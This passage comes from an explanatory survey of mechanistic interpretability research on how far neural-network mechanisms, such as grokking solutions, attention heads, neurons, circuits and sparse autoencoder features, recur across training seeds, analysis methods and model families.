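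A less famous result from Zhong and colleagues may be harder to reconcile with universality. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The paper does not explain most of the networks that failed the test.

Later work narrowed the gap between clocks and pizzas. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that first-layer neurons in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks nearly all compute the same kind of function before the step that removes negative values: a wave in a plus a wave in b. If both waves have the same offset φ, school trigonometry gives

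cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of a's and b's positions on the circle. This sum lies in the same direction from the centre as the midpoint used by the pizza algorithm, but twice as far out. Neurons of this kind receive no other information about a and b, so a layer made of them begins with the same step as the pizza algorithm.

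In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the offsets match. They analysed 703 trained networks and found closely matching offsets whether attention was fixed or learned. The network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock also had the pizza's disc of points in its first layer, rather than the pure clock's points on the rim of the circle. But in one design, where the network received its two inputs side by side instead of added together, the offsets were unrelated and the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring. A simple projection flattens the torus into the disc, so the team treats the two shapes as members of one family.

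Their results remove the best-known counterexample to universality, but small differences in the offsets between the two kinds of transformer remained statistically significant. The teams also classify networks by different criteria. Zhong and colleagues define a pizza by the pattern of its final scores, which can differ greatly even between networks that share a first step. On their scale, where 0 means that the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between a and b, their pizza measured 0.17 and their clock 0.85.

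### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues wanted one description that would cover clocks, pizzas and cosets. They based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. The method works because 91 = 7 × 13, but a prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors.

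McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate clues instead. In the example modulo 7, frequency 1 gave its highest scores to 0, 1 and 2. Frequency 2 gave its highest to 4, 1 and 5, which are neighbours if you count around the circle in steps of 4 (0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3). They call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such run, and the only number in both runs is 1. On this view, the near-misses that distinguish the two networks are the clues each one uses. Clocks and pizzas would then be different ways of carrying out the same plan, much as programmers can write one search procedure with different data structures.

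The description leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ρ is a chosen probability, not a matrix, and δ sets the size of the lead. For a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score, the formula gives 5 frequencies when the modulus n is 59, 7 when it is 590 and 9 when it is 5,900, or about two more for each tenfold increase.

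In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, and for both prime and composite moduli. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding. These learned every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59), so their list of frequencies cannot vary with the seed. Adding an embedding or a second layer cut the number to a handful and made the list vary with the seed again, but the researchers don't know why.

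### Is the unification a discovery or a redescription?

Saying that neurons respond to approximate cosets partly restates the finding that they compute waves. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, and a wave is positive along one continuous stretch of the circle once the numbers are in the right order, so a neuron that computes a wave almost automatically responds to an approximate coset. A loose enough description will fit any collection of networks, and McCracken and colleagues did loosen theirs. They first hypothesized that networks use the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. They then found that networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that did not, and widened the hypothesis to include both kinds.

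The experiments could have contradicted the prediction about the number of frequencies, so it is more than a redescription. A network might have needed a fixed number of frequencies, or a fixed share of those available. But the proof is about sums of cosines, and Chughtai and colleagues' procedure gives the same sums. Anyone who accepted the 2023 account could have derived the same growth, so confirming it supports the wave description in general but does little to favour cosets over matrices.

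A better test of the coset idea is whether networks tend to use exact cosets when they exist. They did with a modulus of 66, where frequencies that share a factor with 66 appeared more often than others. This is also consistent with the renaming argument, because no renaming turns a frequency that shares a factor with a composite modulus into one that doesn't, so training can produce one kind more often than the other.

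McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They point out that their own results and those of Stander and colleagues cover two extremes, groups with very little structure and groups with a great deal. They did not test the groups in between.

### Predicting the solution before training

All these accounts began with trained networks. Deriving the solution from the task and then checking whether training reaches it would be a stronger sign of discovery. Grokking researchers have begun to do this. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the shape of the embeddings for modular addition from commutativity (a + b = b + a) and associativity ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)). If a network has learned both properties well enough, its embeddings must lie on a closed helix, a loop that winds around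 a torus. The argument does not explain why a network would learn these properties in training, or predict how many times the loop will wind around the torus in a given run.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) made a more specific prediction for S₅. Each coordinate of the network's embedding assigns a number to each of the 120 elements, so it is a point in a 120-dimensional space. They used the symmetry of the task to work out which parts of that space could hold a solution. The smallest candidates have 16 dimensions, one for each entry of a 4 × 4 matrix. There are two of them, and the theory does not predict which one a network will use.

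Jeong and colleagues then trained 20 networks with different seeds. All of them memorised the training pairs within 390 steps, but they took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to generalise. All 20 still came to favour the same candidate of the two, the one that the coset circuits use. With a uniform prior, this result gives a 95% probability that more than 87% of seeds would do the same. Jeong and colleagues cannot say why all 20 favoured it. The difference in neuron counts that Wu and colleagues found, 25 against 100, may explain it, but nobody has shown that it does.

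Interventions supported the prediction. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the winning candidate from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Networks confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace could not even fit the training pairs. A small change to the initial embeddings was also enough to overturn the preference. On average, a random embedding has 13.3% of its squared length in each candidate. Raising the losing candidate's share to 15% changed the outcome in three runs out of ten, and 18% changed it in all ten. So the outcome is stable because ordinary seeds rarely give the losing candidate a large enough share, and a slightly different initialisation method might make it vary.

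Agreement between seeds was also incomplete, since the networks shared the predicted part of the embedding but differed in much of the rest. By the end of training, the median network had about 90% of its embedding in the predicted subspace, but eight of the 20 had only 33% to 58% there and still generalised perfectly.

Jeong and colleagues could make their prediction because they had the group's full multiplication table. When they put an ordinary encoder in front of the network, so that it no longer received the group elements directly, the computed subspace was no more useful than a random one of the same size. Language has no such table, so researchers studying language models have to train several networks and measure how much their parts differ.

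## How much do attention heads and circuits vary between training runs of a language model?

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models from scratch to compare attention heads across seeds. They used 13 designs. Twelve had two, four or eight layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and either included or omitted MLPs, the blocks of neurons that normally follow the attention heads in each layer. The thirteenth was GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads and 124 million weights. They trained each design with two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) and counted each pairing of design and optimizer as an architecture, for 26 in total. They trained each of the smaller architectures 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small five times.

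### Matching heads by what they attend to

Head numbers are arbitrary, so Bali and colleagues needed another way to decide which heads to compare. They used attention patterns. At each token in a text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, according to how much information it takes from each. Its pattern for the whole text is a table of these weights. The table has the same rows and columns in any network that splits the text into the same tokens, so the comparison is straightforward:

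1. Run 100 short texts through two networks and record every head's pattern.
2. Compare a head in one network with each head in the same layer of the other, using cosine similarity. This is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns that never put weight on the same token.
3. Average the similarities over the texts and keep the best match.
4. Do the same with every other training run and average the results. This average is the head's stability.

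Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token of the text. Their patterns agree only at the first two positions, where both attend to the first token. On a text of n tokens their similarity is 2/n, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. Text length therefore affects the score even when the networks stay the same. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the texts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attributed this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer texts, but the effect of length on the score probably explains some of the fall.

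### The dip in the middle layers

In one eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1, dropped to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again in the last layers. The other deep models had a similar dip. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

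When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in the other network, rather than only those in the same layer, most of the best matches were still in the same layer, and the scores rose only slightly. Heads in the middle layers were more likely to match one in a neighbouring layer.

Part of the dip may reflect how varied the heads within a layer are. The method does not pair heads one to one, so several heads can match the same head in another network. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, while those in the middle are the most distinctive. In a layer full of near-copies, almost any head will have a good match in another network. Near-copies can be common. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that in models of about a billion weights, between 43% and 78% of heads attend mainly to the first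 token, and any two such heads would match closely whatever else they did.

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not which information it passes on or how later layers use it. Two heads could both attend to the previous token while one copies the token's identity and the other copies its position. Similar attention patterns therefore don't prove that two heads play the same causal role.

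Bali and colleagues ran one causal test on a single network of each kind. They set each head's output to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations tended to become more negative in deeper layers, meaning that unstable heads there mattered more than their stable neighbours. If this is right, the heads researchers most want to explain are among the hardest to find again in another run. But the evidence is weak, because Bali and colleagues call the correlations small and somewhat noisy, and in a layer of eight heads, two unrelated quantities will often show a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. Redundancy among the stable heads could also produce the pattern, since removing one of several near-copies does little damage if the others still work.

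### Weight decay

Half of the models used the optimizer Adam and half used AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly raised the stability of heads in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but it made little difference to shallow models with MLPs. Perplexity hardly changed in most cases, so the extra stability did little harm to the models' predictions.

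Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 architectures with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The correlations they report for two-layer models are exactly 1 or −1 because each is calculated from only two points. AdamW also kept the heads' outputs smaller, as expected if runaway growth in the weights causes some of the instability. They did not vary other training settings, such as the learning rate.

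The amount of seed-dependence therefore varies with the training recipe. Weight decay is standard in training large language models, so the figures for plain Adam may overstate how much their heads vary.

### The residual stream

The heads in a transformer pass information to one another through the residual stream, a shared list of numbers for each token that each layer reads from and adds its own output to. Bali and colleagues compared the residual streams of different training runs and found them consistently more stable than the heads that feed into them. This could explain how networks with different heads make similar predictions.

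The two results come from different measures, though. The residual stream result uses centred kernel alignment, which roughly measures whether texts with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. Rotating the whole space does not change the score. A stability of 0.9 on this measure and 0.7 on the measure for heads would not be on the same scale.

Ignoring rotations is reasonable because they are another symmetry of the network. Every part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to compensate leaves the network's output the same, apart from complications in how it normalises the numbers. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether such rotations account for the differences between nine training runs of Pythia-70M. McCann trained a sparse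 autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a list of candidate features, on one run's residual stream and applied it to another's. It reconstructed the other run's activations less accurately than guessing their average would have.

McCann then used a batch of activations to find the rotation that best lined up the two runs. After this rotation, the autoencoder captured between 85% and 99% of the variation in the second run, always within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on the run it was trained on. Both runs had much the same information in the same arrangement, but along different axes. A tool built for one run can therefore fail completely on another just because the axes differ, which is not a difference in mechanism. The result does not show that every feature carried over, since a few directions with large values can account for most of the variation.

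### Word-sense heads in nine runs

Overall similarity scores don't show what happens to a head with a known job, such as helping a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. Rivière and Trott (2025) studied such heads in *Start Making Sense(s)*. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" back to the adjective. They also measured how well the model separated the two senses by comparing its representations of the word with human ratings of how related the meanings were.

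In the main release of Pythia-14M, head 2 in layer 3 put 76% of its attention on the adjective. Disabling the attention of this head and another in the same layer reduced the model's performance more than disabling two comparison heads did. Rivière and Trott searched for similar heads in the nine versions trained from other seeds, but did not test the effect of disabling them.

The timing varied little between runs. Attention to the adjective increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000, when performance also changed sharply. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* found similarly consistent timing for previous-token heads in the same models. But the head that attended most strongly to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest, which is a real difference, unlike a change in head number.

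It is less clear that the heads were doing the same job. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 in the main model attended mostly to "of", the word just before "lamb". Head 2 seems to be largely a previous-token head that helps with word senses when the adjective comes immediately before the noun. The other head in layer 3 still attended to the adjective. Nobody has run this check on the nine other seeds, so the heads in layers 3 and 4 may be the same mechanism in two places or two different mechanisms that look alike on simple phrases. The ability itself is also weak in such a small model, whose representations explained only 15% of the variation in human ratings, compared with about 60% for the best Pythia model.

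### A causal comparison of five seeds

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seeds by intervention instead of by attention patterns. They used OpenAI's original GPT-2 small and five copies that Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The task was indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once.

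For each test, He and colleagues took a second prompt that differed only in which name was repeated, so that the right answer became "John". They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of some heads, at the last token, with their outputs on the second prompt. If the model now preferred "John", those heads were enough to carry the answer. They tested every head and every pair of the model's 144 heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads. This exhaustive search avoids a weakness of faster methods, which can return different circuits when rerun on the same network (*Certified Circuits*, 2026).

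The table shows how often the best single head and the best pair switched the answer, and the smallest set of heads that did so more than 90% of the time. "8.4" means head 4 in layer 8.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Best single head | Best pair | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 8.7, 10.5 |
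| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 8.7, 9.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

The five seeds gave very similar results. In each network, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% mark. One head in the pair was always in layer 8, and the other was in layer 10 in four networks and layer 9 in the fifth. Two networks share head 7 in layer 8, but this isn't evidence of similarity, because head numbers are arbitrary and, with twelve numbers and five networks, at least one such match is more likely than not.

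With the uniform prior used earlier, five successes out of five give a 95% probability that more than 61% of seeds would follow this pattern. That estimate is somewhat too high because the description of the pattern comes from the same five networks.

He and colleagues emphasise that when the required success rate is raised from 90% to 95%, seeds 49 and 343 need a third head, while the others still need two. This difference depends on the choice of threshold. The success rates of the best pairs vary smoothly from 90.5% to 97.5%, so a threshold of 95% turns a modest difference in success rate into a difference in the number of heads. In one of the five models, the best pair's success rate crossed 95% twice during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97%. Circuit size therefore varies no more between the seeds than it can within a single training run.

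OpenAI's model is much less like the others, since its best pair switched the answer less than half the time. The seed could explain this, but OpenAI also used its own training data, and the Stanford models scale attention scores differently. One run of OpenAI's recipe is not enough to separate these causes.

The experiment covers only part of the circuit. He and colleagues changed what heads did at the last token, after earlier parts of the network had detected which name was repeated. Those earlier parts could vary from seed to seed without affecting the results. We also don't know whether the two heads divide the work the same way in each network.

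Mechanisms can also vary between seeds on simpler tasks. He et al. trained 30 tiny recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that could switch the answer at least 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

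### Individual neurons

Single neurons vary far more. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the same family of Stanford models, with five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and matched each neuron in one network to the neuron in each other network whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation will occur by chance among tens of thousands of candidates, so they subtracted the best correlation obtained with random mixtures of neurons and called a neuron universal if the remainder averaged more than 0.5.

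In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the cut-off of 0.5, compared with about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The cut-off is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and more neurons would have passed a lower one. Still, most neurons in these models had no close counterpart in other training runs of the same model.

The universal neurons were active less often than most, had large weights and usually had a clear interpretation. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. A neuron with a good match in one network usually had a good match in all of them. Researchers tend to publish the neurons they can interpret, so published neurons may be more reproducible than neurons in general.

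Two networks could represent the same properties even when agreement between their neurons is low. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, and each network could distribute the same properties among its neurons differently.

### Variation over training and between sizes

Before these comparisons across seeds, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether circuits survive further training and recur in larger models. It found circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 points in training. It used only one training run for each model size, so its results don't show whether circuits vary between seeds.

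Individual heads often changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover, a head that copies the correct name in the "Mary and John" task, after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that function, and a head in another layer replaced it. The model's performance remained steady throughout.

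To find out whether the procedure had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit for the name task at the end of training. It has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. Others use this to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. The name movers copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely.

They then measured how much of the total effect at each step passed through the expected kinds of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it did not shift abruptly when individual heads changed function. This is good evidence that the procedure can persist even when the heads that carry it out change. But at some steps, nearly half of the effect may have come from outside the expected kinds of head.

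The same steps appeared in the larger models, with one exception. Unlike the others, the circuit in Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Tigges and colleagues treat this as a small difference between sizes, but with one run per size it could equally be a difference between seeds. They also caution that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might show less agreement.

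### Variation between families

Models from different developers differ in their data, architecture and training settings as well as their seeds. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights decide which of two numbers is larger. In Alibaba's Qwen family, models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread over many parts.

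Other comparisons from 2026 also found large differences. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that models of about a billion weights use different heads for the "Mary and John" task, and that the kind of attention pattern that carries the answer also differs between architectures. *Beyond Patching* found that GPT-2 small recalls a person's profession using internal components it shares with tasks about gender, while Pythia-160M uses separate components, though the measurements for Pythia-160M were noisier.

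Some properties do carry over between models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) summarises attention in 67 models from 38 families, both token by token and head by head. The models largely agreed on which tokens in a document attract attention, with a correlation of 0.87 between each model and the consensus of the rest. The head-by-head profiles had a correlation of 0.99 between different documents within one model, but only 0.37 between models of different architectures. *Towards Universality* compared transformers with Mamba, a type of language model that does not use attention. Most features were similar in the two, as was the structure of their circuits for continuing repeated sequences.

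None of these studies can show how much of the difference between two families comes from their recipes rather than chance, because that requires several seeds of each family. For example, someone who had only He and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and one Stanford model would see circuits with different numbers of heads, and might attribute the difference to the seed. The other four Stanford models make that explanation less likely, because they all resemble the first.

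### How far the evidence supports the critics

The critics' third premise, that mechanisms vary with the seed, is true of the exact parts that researchers usually name in their papers. A head's number doesn't identify the corresponding head in another run, most neurons have no close counterpart, and even a head's layer can change. But the seed comparisons also found regularities that researchers would have predicted correctly from one network, such as when word-sense heads form and roughly where the answer to the "Mary and John" task enters the last position.

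None of these studies found two training runs of the same language-model recipe that solve a task by different procedures. This is only limited evidence that the procedures match, because no study worked out the full procedure in several seeds and compared the results. Tigges and colleagues reconstructed a procedure, but followed it over training and across model sizes. The seed comparisons also used small models. The largest, GPT-2 medium, has about 350 million weights, far fewer than the models most people use today.

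The critics' conclusion also depends on how often a mechanism recurs, which an average similarity doesn't measure. A stability of 0.70 for a head could mean that every run has a roughly similar head, or that 70% of runs have an exact copy and the rest have nothing like it.

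## How much of the variation comes from the analysis method rather than the network?

Two researchers can analyse the same trained network and find different circuits, which complicates any comparison between networks. Suppose the circuits found in two networks share half their connections. If two analyses of the first network would also have produced circuits that share only half, the comparison gives no evidence that the networks differ.

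Repeated analyses can disagree because they use different examples, in which case more data would help. But sometimes several explanations pass every test the researchers apply, and no amount of data would single one out. This is called non-identifiability, by analogy with a problem in statistics.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits always gave the right answer. They interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

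The same neuron can be interpreted as computing different functions, depending on which values the analyst counts as "on". For example, a neuron that adds inputs A and B has a value of 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one is 1, and 2 if both are. If any value above 0.5 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only values above 1.5 count, it computes AND. The interpretation also has to fit the neurons that come later, which rules out some combinations of interpretations but leaves many.

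Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse order, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. They looked for neurons whose values could represent those steps, then overwrote the values to check whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

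When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These totals exaggerate the variety, since a circuit and the same circuit with one spare connection count as two. Networks that had to compute several gates at once also had fewer interpretations, so language models, which compute a great deal, may have fewer too. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone.

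Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction and control without being the only one. Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem when comparing networks. One researcher might find the first XOR algorithm in network A, and another might find the second in network B, even though both networks match both algorithms equally well.

### Circuit discovery as an estimate

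Nobody can test every circuit in a language model. Researchers usually score each edge, meaning a connection between two components, and keep the edges with the highest scores:

1. Take a prompt and a corrupted version of it that calls for a different answer.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted version. The change in the output is the edge's score.
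3. Average the scores over many prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the largest averages.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that an edge's average score over a sample of prompts is a statistical estimate of its average over all prompts of that kind. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a popular method that approximates the scores instead of overwriting every edge, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

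Averaging over n prompts divides this error by √n. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an error of about 10% of the mean. An error of that size doesn't change whether an edge far above the cut-off is included in the circuit, but an edge close to the cut-off may be included with one sample of prompts and excluded with another.

To measure the effect, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. This kind of resampling is called a bootstrap. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index:

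J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

The similarity of two circuits can be scored by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 score 72/128, or 0.56, which was also the average score across three models and three tasks. Circuits were more similar across newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts, with average scores of 0.79 and 0.80 respectively. Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights, two reasonable choices of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the same task, with only three edges in common.

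Many of these circuits were poor explanations. The bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Some circuits had fewer than ten edges, and replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 0.71. Some of the instability may therefore come from circuits that are too small to explain the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in the circuit's error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum index for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend showing how the circuit changes with other settings and with the strength of the corruption. They note that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because better estimates might remove some of it.

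### What better methods can and cannot fix

The search procedure itself can cause variation. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer, and the resulting circuits varied substantially. Order can matter when two heads back each other up, since ACDC may remove whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other.

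Better scoring reduces the variation in some cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves a standard shortcut for scoring edges, which changes the corrupted prompt into the original in small steps. The standard method multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average slope, where the slope is how strongly the output responds to the edge. The new version multiplies the change in each step by the slope in that step, then adds the results. Suppose the activation rises by 9 while the slope is 1, then by 1 while the slope is 5. The standard score is 10 × 3 = 30, but the edge actually contributed 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, circuits found with the new scores overlapped at least as much as those found with the old ones, and often more.

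Other variation comes from the network itself. Wu and colleagues also looked at how GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. So a single network can handle what people would call one task in different ways, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that averaging over such prompts can mix several mechanisms into one circuit. This need not conflict with the stability under paraphrasing that Méloux and colleagues reported, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task.

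A comparison of two networks could go wrong for the same reason. Both networks might contain both circuits, and the mix of templates in each dataset would determine which circuit the researchers found.

### When different circuits do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Their prompts contained a random series of words and later repeated its beginning, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should answer "D". They sorted words into four frequency bands, added a mixed control condition, and ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same condition and for pairs from different conditions.

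| Model | Same condition | Different conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same kind of word overlap by only 0.39, while a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit typically overlap by about 0.37. The low overlap between rare-word and common-word circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model has two mechanisms. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, so poor circuits can't explain this much disagreement.

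The circuits also performed the same function. A circuit's accuracy on another sample of the same kind was within 2% of its accuracy on the sample used to find it. Edges found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

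To check that the tests could detect a difference when one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from memory when they saw another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts in six of these networks, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss differences inside a component or between positions in the text, because they treat each edge as a single unit.

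*CircuitSteer* (2026) compared circuits found in Google's Gemma-2-2B using two samples of examples. The circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks. Vectors built from these circuits, which are added to the model's activations to change its behaviour, had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Some of that agreement is automatic, since each vector averages over many features.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. About 48% of the circuits located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and about 44% in late layers.

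The low overlap is partly due to differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit with 10 edges can't have an overlap score above 0.001 with one that has 10,000. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most.

Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the examples, while Mahale also changed the method for removing parts of the network and the metric for judging the result, which can change what a circuit explains. Mahale found that the choice of metric mattered most and that the sample of prompts hardly mattered. This finding comes from only one model and one task, so it is hard to say how general it is, but researchers who compare two networks should use the same settings for both.

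### Sparse autoencoders on a fixed model

A sparse autoencoder is a trained network with its own random seed, so the features it finds can change even when the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the autoencoders' initial weights. The researchers matched features one to one across the two autoencoders. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two directions that detect the features and between the two that reconstruct them.

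Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and found that two of them shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a feature can be interpretable and still be missing from another autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

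Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that reconstruct features, and they also used a different model.

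The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and still did much less damage.

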